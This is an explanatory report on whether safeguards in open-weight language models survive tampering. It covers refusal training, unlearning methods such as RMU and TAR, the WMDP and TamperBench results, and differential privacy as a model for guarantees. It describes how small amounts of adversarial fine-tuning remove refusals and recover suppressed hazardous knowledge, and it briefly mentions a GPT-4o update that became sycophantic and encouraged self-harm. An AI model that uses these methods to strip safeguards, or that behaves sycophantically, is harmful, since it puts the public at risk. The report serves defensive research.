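# Training-Time Guarantees and Behavioural Safeguards Against the Recovery of Dangerous Capabilities in Language Models

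## What is capability recovery, and what would a guarantee against it have to say?

Capability recovery means regaining an ability that the developer of an AI model suppressed or tried to leave out, by training the released model further or altering it in some other way. Most of the abilities at issue would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers of language models usually respond with behavioural safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards change what the model says or does without limiting the abilities it still has. A training-time guarantee would be a proved bound that follows from how the developer trained the model and holds against every attacker in some stated class. Such bounds already exist for the privacy of training data, but it is not even obvious what a developer would promise about dangerous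 capabilities.

### Training, and who holds the weights

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. Training adjusts them. In pretraining, the developer does this in many small steps to improve the model's predictions of an enormous body of text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining.

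Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use, and takes much less computation. Its main tool is fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals when they occur. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), methods like these discourage a model from using an ability on common inputs but leave the ability itself intact. Anyone who has the weights and some suitable data can also fine-tune the model to comply with dangerous requests.

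Most users never have the weights. They send text to a provider, which runs the model and sends text back. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, check who its customers are, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and they can inspect the data that customers submit. Most of these controls don't apply to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control over deployment they require: removing dangerous knowledge, training the model to refuse, wrapping it in filters and monitors, and restricting who may use it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters and access rules.

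A developer can release the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic and willing to encourage self-harm, it went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count has over 3 million downloads a month. Any protection meant to last after release therefore has to be in the weights themselves. Its tamper resistance is the degree to which it survives deliberate changes to those weights.

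### Outputs, contents and learning speed

"The model can't do X" has at least three meanings, which a harmless example helps to distinguish. Lee and colleagues trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean. Suppose the developer wants to release the model without its ability in Korean.

The developer might aim to change the model's outputs, so that a Korean prompt gets a refusal or noise. A more ambitious aim would be to remove Korean from the weights, so that nobody who inspected them would find it encoded there. Or the developer might aim to slow learning, measured by how much Korean text and computation somebody would need to make the model fluent. This amount is the recovery cost, and an attacker who holds the weights would have to supply it.

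Lee and colleagues tested, under nearly ideal conditions, whether correcting a model's outputs also removes the underlying capability. They trained a second model of the same design on the English billion alone. This reference model, which they call the "oracle", is what the same training would have produced without the protected data. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the measured difference between the two was close to zero. Finally, they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the result worst for the defender. The copy learned Korean much faster than the reference model did.

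In a control experiment, a network with random initial weights was trained to copy the same outputs, and it then learned Korean at roughly the reference model's pace. Both copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, but only the one that had previously learned Korean regained it quickly, which shows that the difference came from that earlier learning. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

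What a model contains and how quickly it learns can also vary separately, which is less intuitive. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of invented people and then applied unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain things. Some of the resulting models served as known cases because Kaleem had frozen their lower layers during unlearning, so they still contained the facts by construction. Asking questions could not distinguish these models from ones that had never seen the facts, with scores between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the network's internal activity, did distinguish them.

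The results so far favour probes, but Kaleem also tested standard unlearning methods applied to the whole network. In several of the resulting models, probes found no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never been taught them, yet these models relearned the facts far faster than the never-taught model learned them. The relearning test trains on half of the forgotten people and scores the other half, so the gain can't come from giving the model the answers. These are small models and one-word facts, and the size of the effect may well not carry over to large models. Still, the result shows that a clean probe is not enough to establish how fast a model will learn.

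*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an even starker theoretical case, a model with a single weight *a* that receives an input *X* of +1 or −1 and returns *aX*. The skill to keep out of the model is returning *X* itself. If the model is released with *a* = 0, its output is always zero, which carries no information about the right answer. The squared-error loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 takes *a* to 1 and the loss to zero. The model can gain the whole skill in one step because the input already contains everything the task needs. A language model that had never seen Korean but had read a great deal of Japanese might be in a similar but less extreme position.

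No safeguard can make recovery impossible. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much biology text it took to bring a model trained on English Wikipedia up to an ordinary standard in biology. It took 13 million tokens after a common unlearning method, and 85 million when the biology articles had been left out of training from the start. Casper and colleagues conclude more generally that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that defences can at best make recovery difficult.

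### WMDP, and what a score at chance shows

Work on actual hazards mostly relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. One version of the paper gives a total of 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. The benchmark is a proxy because publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. The questions instead cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive.

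WMDP tests what a model knows but not whether it would help with a dangerous request. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure knowledge and compliance separately and multiply them. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 70% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.035. If someone removes the model's refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score rises to 0.665, even though the model has gained no new knowledge.

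Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, now better known as RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and holds it steady elsewhere. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the computer security questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, while a general-knowledge exam slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. (With 1,520 biology questions, 29.3% is nearly four standard errors above guessing, so "near chance" is not quite chance.)

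Such a score shows only which of four letters the model ranks highest, so it cannot establish that the model lacks the knowledge. A model whose internal activity turns to noise whenever virology comes up will pick letters more or less at random, even if its weights still encode the answers. Li and colleagues note that models may possess more knowledge than their outputs reveal. They also tried linear probes, which did only slightly better than guessing, and they state that their method does not stop relearning in open models. Kaleem later found that RMU could reduce probe accuracy to that of a model never taught the material, even though the model treated with RMU then relearned it faster than one that had never undergone unlearning.

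Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that lacks an answer from one that suppresses it, even when the model's output probabilities hint at the difference. Every unlearned model that Kaleem examined gave the correct city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. The unlearned models may therefore be suppressing the answer, since a model with no information about a person would have no basis for ranking that person's birthplace so low. Comparing probabilities with those of a never-taught model is a finer test, but it can also miss capabilities that are easy to recover. The Korean copy that matched its reference model's probabilities should pass this test, yet it relearned quickly.

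### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for the Korean example might read as follows: "With probability at least 99% over the randomness in training, anyone who fine-tunes the released weights by gradient descent on Korean text will need at least 80% as many tokens as the reference model would to reach the same level of Korean." Nobody has proved this, and the numbers are made up, but the guarantee needs every phrase in it.

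The term "Korean" is vague because the guarantee could cover a specific dataset, such as a billion tokens of labelled Korean text, or the ability to understand Korean. These differ, since a model might get some of that ability from loanwords, bilingual web pages or related languages. "The same level" also needs a definition, usually a threshold on test loss or accuracy.

Then there is the attacker. Rosati and colleagues specify one by an attack protocol: which weights the attacker trains, with what optimiser, what step sizes and what random sampling. They call a bound attack-relative if it covers a single protocol, and robust if it covers every protocol in a family. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, give a good example of a stated threat model on the experimental side. Their attacker has full access to the weights and searches over 40 settings for each attack, and an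 attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a general exam. Without that condition some attacked models look harmful because they comply with everything, when in fact they are too damaged to be of use to anybody. (All 21 models they tested fell to at least one attack.)

The bound could be measured in training steps, tokens, computation or money. The choice matters because, as Casper and colleagues point out, thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The data needed for fine-tuning might be scarce.

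The 99% is needed because training is random. A different seed or data order gives different weights, so we have to specify whether a bound holds for every model the procedure could produce, for the average one, or with some stated probability.

Finally, a relative guarantee is weak if the reference model can learn the capability quickly. If a model that never saw Korean can learn it in an afternoon, then proving that the released model learns it no faster only guarantees that recovery will take at least an afternoon. An absolute bound, such as "at least a million dollars of computation", would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to show that learning Korean costs that much whichever model the attacker starts from.

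Developers and researchers mostly offer a different kind of statement: our tests did not recover the capability. The two differ in direction as well as in strength. Write τ(A) for the number of steps that attack A needs, and let B be a proved bound. Then, so long as the attacks that the testers tried belong to the class that the bound covers,

B ≤ smallest τ(A) over all attacks in the class ≤ smallest τ(A) over the attacks tried.

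Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know the least fine-tuning that would recover a dangerous capability. A proof gives a lower bound on that amount. Testing gives an upper bound, which new attacks can only lower. Casper and colleagues report that researchers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but that the best defences last several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Tests have the advantage of using real models and real attacks, whereas a proof can easily be correct but useless. Under the definition that Rosati and colleagues use, for example, a bound is nontrivial if it exceeds a single update.

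Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of training data can shift the distribution of models that training produces. It specifies all of these parts, and nothing an attacker later does to the weights alone can weaken it. But it ordinarily protects a single record, such as one document or one person's data. Korean is spread over a billion tokens, and dangerous knowledge may be spread over textbooks and papers that a useful model should be trained on. Could a bound of this kind cover a capability, and would the resulting model still be useful enough for anyone to want it?

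## How durable are refusal training and other safeguards added after training?

Most developers who release a model's weights protect it with refusal training, which has no proved bound and which a small amount of further training usually undoes. Researchers have tried to build stronger safeguards that target the dangerous knowledge itself or make the model hard to retrain. Several of these did well in their inventors' own tests, but other teams have since broken most of them with tens or hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They are still useful, mainly where nobody is trying hard to remove them or where the attacker doesn't have the weights.

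### Why refusals come undone

Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse a question about growing a virus that it would previously have been fairly likely to answer. The model still uses much of the same knowledge for questions it should answer, such as how a vaccine works. Somebody who wants the old behaviour back therefore doesn't have to teach it any virology, and only has to make it more likely to answer than to refuse.

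In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could compromise the refusals of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the attack through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data could weaken refusals. One plausible reason is that ordinary instruction data consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so training on them mainly rewards compliance.

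This now happens outside the laboratory too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues compared models' dangerous capability with and without safeguards, and called the difference the safety gap. They calculated dangerous capability as described earlier, by multiplying accuracy on WMDP by the rate of compliance with dangerous requests. They tested five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion. To measure compliance on biology, they asked each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and used an automated grader to judge whether the model had helped.

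In the Llama family, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance was below 0.05 for every Llama model as released except Llama-3.3-70B, which already complied unusually often. At 95% compliance, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.

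Larger models know more but also refuse more reliably, so their measured danger stays roughly flat as they grow. The gap between that measurement and what they can do without safeguards therefore widens with size, and a developer who tests only the released version won't see it. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards stripped out. OpenAI did run such a test on its gpt-oss models and found that adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is reassuring about what those models could do after tampering, but it doesn't show that their refusals survived it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now treats a worst-case test under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release,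 on the grounds that a developer who publishes weights is in effect releasing every variant that others might make from them.

The product is a rough measure and may well overstate the danger, because a model that picks the right letter on WMDP might still write poor instructions. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models, though another removal method left quality about the same. The Llama and Qwen models had only ordinary safety training and were not built to withstand tampering, so the study leaves open whether a model designed for that would do better.

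### TamperBench and the defences it compares

Hossain and colleagues included such models in TamperBench, the set of tests that all 21 of their models failed. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Most were deliberate attacks, but some used harmless data to imitate a well-meaning developer who accidentally damages a model's refusals while adapting it. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, then scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was.

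All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that was most effective against each. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93. The most damaging kind of attack averaged 0.84, only slightly more than the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful data.

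Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After an attack, post-trained Qwen3 models were usually slightly less harmful than the corresponding base models, while post-trained Llama-3 models were slightly more harmful. The attacked Llama-3 models refused about as often with or without post-training, but the post-trained ones seem to have written better answers when they complied.

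Hossain and colleagues tested special defences in two ways. They attacked five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose weights the defences' inventors had published, and they applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. The best was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated attacks. The published TAR version lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it answered only about 18% of a general exam correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it cut the average score under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

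The other defences did worse. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

Defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this attack, it cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength attack raised the score of every version they tried, tuned or not, to at least 0.82. A defence can be useful for preventing accidental misuse and still be almost useless against a skilled attacker with a budget. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two cases in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for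 Open-Weight Safety*, calling the first a "safety regime" and the second a "security regime".

### RMU, representation noising and TAR

TamperBench measures refusals. Removing a model's refusals would matter much less if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, so several defences are designed to remove that knowledge after pretraining.

RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published along with WMDP, works on a model's internal activity. As text passes through the network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, which the next layer reads. RMU fine-tunes the model on two collections of text, a "forget" set of hazardous material and a "retain" set of general material. In the form described in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), the training minimises a loss with two terms:

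L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the activity at a chosen layer when the model reads text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the same activity in the original model. The vector *u* has a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far activity is pushed in that direction, and α sets the weight given to the retain set. The first term drives activity on hazardous text towards a meaningless target, which leaves the later layers little useful information. The second term keeps activity on all other text as it was.

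Neither term requires the model to lose the knowledge. The Alignment Forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* concluded that much of RMU's effect comes from scrambling the model's activations, although some of the knowledge remained hard to reach by other means.

Representation noising uses a similar idea. It trains the model so that its internal activity on harmful material looks random, in the hope that this leaves little structure for fine-tuning to build on. Both methods alter the model once and do not adapt to what an attacker does afterwards.

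TAR tries to anticipate the attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has some ordinary safeguard. At each step of the defender's training they copy the model, let a simulated attacker fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, and measure how much of the safeguard has survived. They then adjust the original weights so that the attacked copy would have come out safer. In symbols, with θ for the weights, they minimise

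λ₁ · E_attack [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where *L*_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, *L*_retain is low when the model that the defender will release remains useful, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two. Working out exactly how each original weight influences the result of a 64-step attack would be very expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights: they find which direction would make the attacked copy safer and move the original weights in that direction. For hazardous knowledge they repeat this 750 times.

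The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option, making the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, but the model learned to make the loss spike for only the first few steps of an attack, after which the simulated attacker recovered and continued as usual. Rewarding the attacked copy for high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability evenly over possible next words and so conveys little, worked better. With this objective, the defence eventually held for all 64 steps.

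In its own paper's tests, TAR largely prevented the recovery of hazardous knowledge. The tests used up to 26 attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by default for 500 steps each, and averaged the outcomes. On WMDP's biology questions, where the undefended model scored 70.5%, the RMU model rose from 31.2% before the attacks to 64.9% after them, while the TAR model rose from 28.1% to 35.2%. In chemistry and computer security, the TAR model ended at 27.1% and 28.6%, close to guessing. TAR also lowered scores on general exam questions outside the protected subject by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

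Tamirisa and colleagues also found that protection varied when attacks differed from the ones they had simulated. They expected later work to fix this easily, which now looks optimistic. A defence that learns from examples of attacks is not guaranteed to stop attacks outside those examples, and an attacker who has the weights can keep trying different ones.

### How fast the knowledge comes back

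Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then tested nine of these defences, each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using five training settings, they fine-tuned each defended model until it scored above 0.60 on WMDP's biology questions. The nine models initially scored between 0.204 and 0.337. In one setting, all nine passed 0.60 within 23 to 70 steps on average and ended between 0.610 and 0.638.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Average steps to pass 0.60 in that setting | Result in the slowest setting |
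|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.259 | 30 | 0.558 after 510 steps |
| Representation noising | 0.325 | 30 | 0.468 after 510 steps |
| TAR | 0.290 | 66 | 0.307 after 510 steps |
| No defence | 0.482 | 20 | passed 0.60 after 93 steps |

TAR's durability depends heavily on the fine-tuning setting. In the slowest setting, 510 steps barely moved the score, but in another, TAR lasted only 66 steps. Someone who tested only the slowest setting could have reported in good faith that TAR resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The lower figure is the relevant one because an attacker can choose the setting.

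The runs stopped soon after a model passed 0.60, so the final scores don't show how high the models might have gone. The undefended model, in the bottom row, started at only 0.482 and needed 20 steps to pass 0.60, so the nine defences added only 3 to 50 steps to the attack. A different model, whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its pretraining data, had reached only 0.476 after 510 steps in the setting where the nine defences failed.

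If 20 steps can lift an undefended model by 15 percentage points, though, some of the rise in the defended models may also come from new learning or practice with the question format, rather than the return of suppressed knowledge. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a design that helps to separate these effects. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80% of them, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They chose the split so that the facts in one part reveal as little as possible about those in the other. On a version of the WMDP biology questions, the model scored 64.0% originally, 26.7% after unlearning with RMU, and 49.8% after relearning. The fine-tuning data contained few clues to the tested facts, so most of the recovered knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

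Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation. A model's internal activity on hazardous text varies mostly along a small number of directions, which many different texts share. Existing unlearning methods make most of their changes along these same directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there, while changes along the less prominent directions were more likely to survive. (They support this with a simplified theory of how fast each direction recovers.)

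Their remedy is to leave the shared directions out of the calculation, so that unlearning has to act on the others. They combined it with an earlier technique that treats the gradients in a similar way, and with an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original values. With this combination, relearning raised the biology score from 22.8% to only 26.4%, and the computer security score from 25.9% to 31.6%. General exam scores fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.5% and 64.7%, whereas RMU alone had cut them to 45.5% in the biology experiment.

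That is the best result of the group, and the method doesn't reduce the model's usefulness as heavily as TAR does. Much of the improvement comes from the earlier technique, which lowered the biology score after relearning to 29.7% even without the new remedy. The new remedy alone brought only a slight improvement. A more serious reservation is that the 26.4%, like the 35.2% that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for TAR in 2024, reflects only the attacks that the defence's own developers tried. Xiao and colleagues did include an attack adapted to their defence, but they concentrate on relearning and don't cover every other way of altering a model. Given what happened to TAR, it would be sensible to wait until another team has tried to break this defence before relying on it.

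### What these safeguards are good for

Almost all of this evidence concerns attackers who have the weights and are prepared to train them. Behavioural safeguards can still be quite effective for the many people who misuse a model without having its weights, and for the many who have the weights but mean no harm. These safeguards also have practical advantages that more durable methods lack.

Refusal training is inexpensive, and a developer can repeat it whenever somebody finds a gap. Mistakes in filtering the pretraining data are harder to fix. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

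Refusals can also depend on the request, not just the subject. A model can explain to a medical student how a virus enters a cell and still decline to help someone make the virus more transmissible, even though the two answers draw on much of the same biology. Methods that remove knowledge are less selective. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, the model kept most of its college-level biology and computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the reduction in risk would outweigh the damage to the model. The problem is especially awkward in computer security, since the people who defend a network need to know much of what an attacker knows.

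When the provider keeps the weights, users can attack only through prompts, or through a fine-tuning service if the provider sells one. Unlearning looks considerably stronger against prompts than against retraining. Li and colleagues took two questions that the model Yi-34B refused to answer and ran an automated search for prompts that would get the answers out. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model, but on the unlearned model it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. This evidence is limited because the test covered only two questions.

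Fine-tuning services are a weak point. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting the release of weights leaves the underlying vulnerability untouched, because ten examples could compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. The vulnerability does remain, but a provider that keeps the weights can do more about it. It can inspect the customer's data, although attackers can sometimes craft data that passes. It can also mix safety examples into the customer's training run or repair the model afterwards. As Hossain and colleagues note, defences that act during or after fine-tuning require central control, so they do nothing for a model that somebody has downloaded and is training on their own machine.

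A provider with that control can also offer different models to different people. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned version to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, so that people with a good reason to want dual-use knowledge can still get it. This arrangement depends on the provider keeping both sets of weights private. If the public got even the unlearned weights, the figures from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning could restore much of what unlearning removed, at least as measured by WMDP.

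## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how does training deliver it?

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of randomised procedures that take data as input, such as training a neural network. A procedure has this property if adding or removing one piece of data can change the probability of any result only slightly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for statistics about people. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained from scratch with DP. The bound on each piece of data's influence also covers anything that anyone later does to the weights, as long as they don't go back to the training data.

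### The definition

The simplest example is a survey method from 1965. To estimate how many people used illegal drugs last week, a researcher asks each respondent to toss a coin in private. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Ted works through the probabilities in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on a blog about privacy research. A drug user answers yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a yes is only three-to-one evidence of drug use, and the respondent can always attribute it to the coin. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second toss, which leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

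The general definition replaces the survey with any randomised procedure M, and the one respondent with any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, meaning datasets that differ in a single record. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, state it as follows. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

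The probabilities come from M's own randomness, such as the coin tosses, not from uncertainty about the data. Either dataset can be D, so the inequality limits how much a record can raise or lower the probability of a result. In the survey, the ratio is at most 3 without an added term, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0.

"Differ in a single record" has more than one meaning. Under the add/remove convention, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under the exchange convention, the datasets are the same size and one record differs. An exchange amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so the same ε is a stronger guarantee under this convention. A developer also has to choose the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record, such as a sentence, a document or everything a person wrote. An ε of 2 protects a novelist much less if the unit is a sentence than if it is everything the novelist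 wrote.

The parameter ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 they must be identical, so the output can't depend on the data and is useless. At ε = 2 they can differ by a factor of about 7.4. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, note that ε = 8, a level researchers have accepted to keep models accurate, allows a factor of about 3,000. They call the worst-case meaning of such a bound dubious.

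δ depends on both how likely the guarantee is to fail and how badly it fails. Ted's *The privacy loss random variable* shows that the common description of δ as the probability of failure is therefore slightly off. In an example that adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise to a count, the ratio exceeds 3 about 5.4% of the time, but mostly by a little, and the correct δ is about 1.1%. Still, δ has to be tiny. A procedure that did nothing but publish each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With N records, it would expose δN of them on average, which is why Fioretto and colleagues recommend a δ much smaller than 1/N.

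### What an attacker can learn

The definition also limits how much anyone can learn from the output. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained on a particular letter. Their odds are 1 to 99. When δ is negligible, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2 the odds rise to at most 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of about 6.9%. (They can also fall, to no less than about 0.14%.) The same calculation for other cases gives these upper limits:

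| Suspicion beforehand | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 97% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

So ε = 2 gives moderate protection, but at ε = 8 the bound would allow an attacker to become nearly certain from almost any initial belief.

These limits hold even if an attacker knows every other record in the dataset, fully understands the training procedure and has unlimited computing power. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the `Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, formalised this claim for attackers with arbitrary outside information and showed that a version of it also holds when δ is above zero. Because the argument does not assume any particular method of attack, the bound also applies to methods not yet invented.

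### Noise inside the training loop

Nobody has a good way to calculate how much one record can affect the final weights of a neural network. Noise added to the weights after normal training would therefore have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) instead limited the influence of each record during training. Their method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network.

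In ordinary training, the developer takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to move the weights to reduce the model's error on that batch. The weights then take a small step in that direction. DP-SGD changes this in the following way:

1. Choose the batch at random, including each of the N examples independently with a small probability q.
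2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch, instead of one for the whole batch.
3. Shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, so that its length becomes exactly C. With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
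5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as usual.

In symbols, with g_i for the gradient of example i and η for the step size, the new weights are

θ − (η / qN) · [ Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise ]

The proof depends on the clipping in step 3. Gradients have no natural maximum, so without clipping a single unusual example could dominate the sum, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most C. The noisy sums for the two datasets therefore have overlapping distributions, with centres at most C apart and a spread of σC. The maximum distance and the spread are both proportional to C, so C cancels and the protection in one step depends only on the noise multiplier σ. This reasoning holds regardless of what the examples contain or how the network works.

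Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they usually clip the batch's average gradient. That wouldn't help here, since one example could already have determined the average. Clipping each example's gradient separately is slow, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, identifies computing these separate gradients as the slowest part of DP-SGD.

Random sampling adds to the protection because an attacker doesn't know whether a given example was in a given batch. If the sampling probability q is small, it probably wasn't. When ε is small, a step that is ε-private for the examples in its batch is roughly qε-private for the whole dataset.

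### Adding up thousands of steps

Training takes many steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. Exact statistics can expose private information when combined. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $505,000, which reveals that the newcomer earns $630,000. With differential privacy, the privacy loss adds up at a known rate. If one procedure is ε₁-private and another is ε₂-private, publishing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private, because the probabilities multiply and so the exponents add. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls this property, known as composition, the most important one that differential privacy has.

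Abadi and colleagues proved that the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. Their accounting method, the moments accountant, tracks the whole distribution of this loss, which varies because the noise sometimes points towards the example having been in the training data and sometimes away from it. Simply adding up the losses overstates the total because it assumes that every step reveals as much as it possibly could. After thousands of steps, that sum would be too large to be useful.

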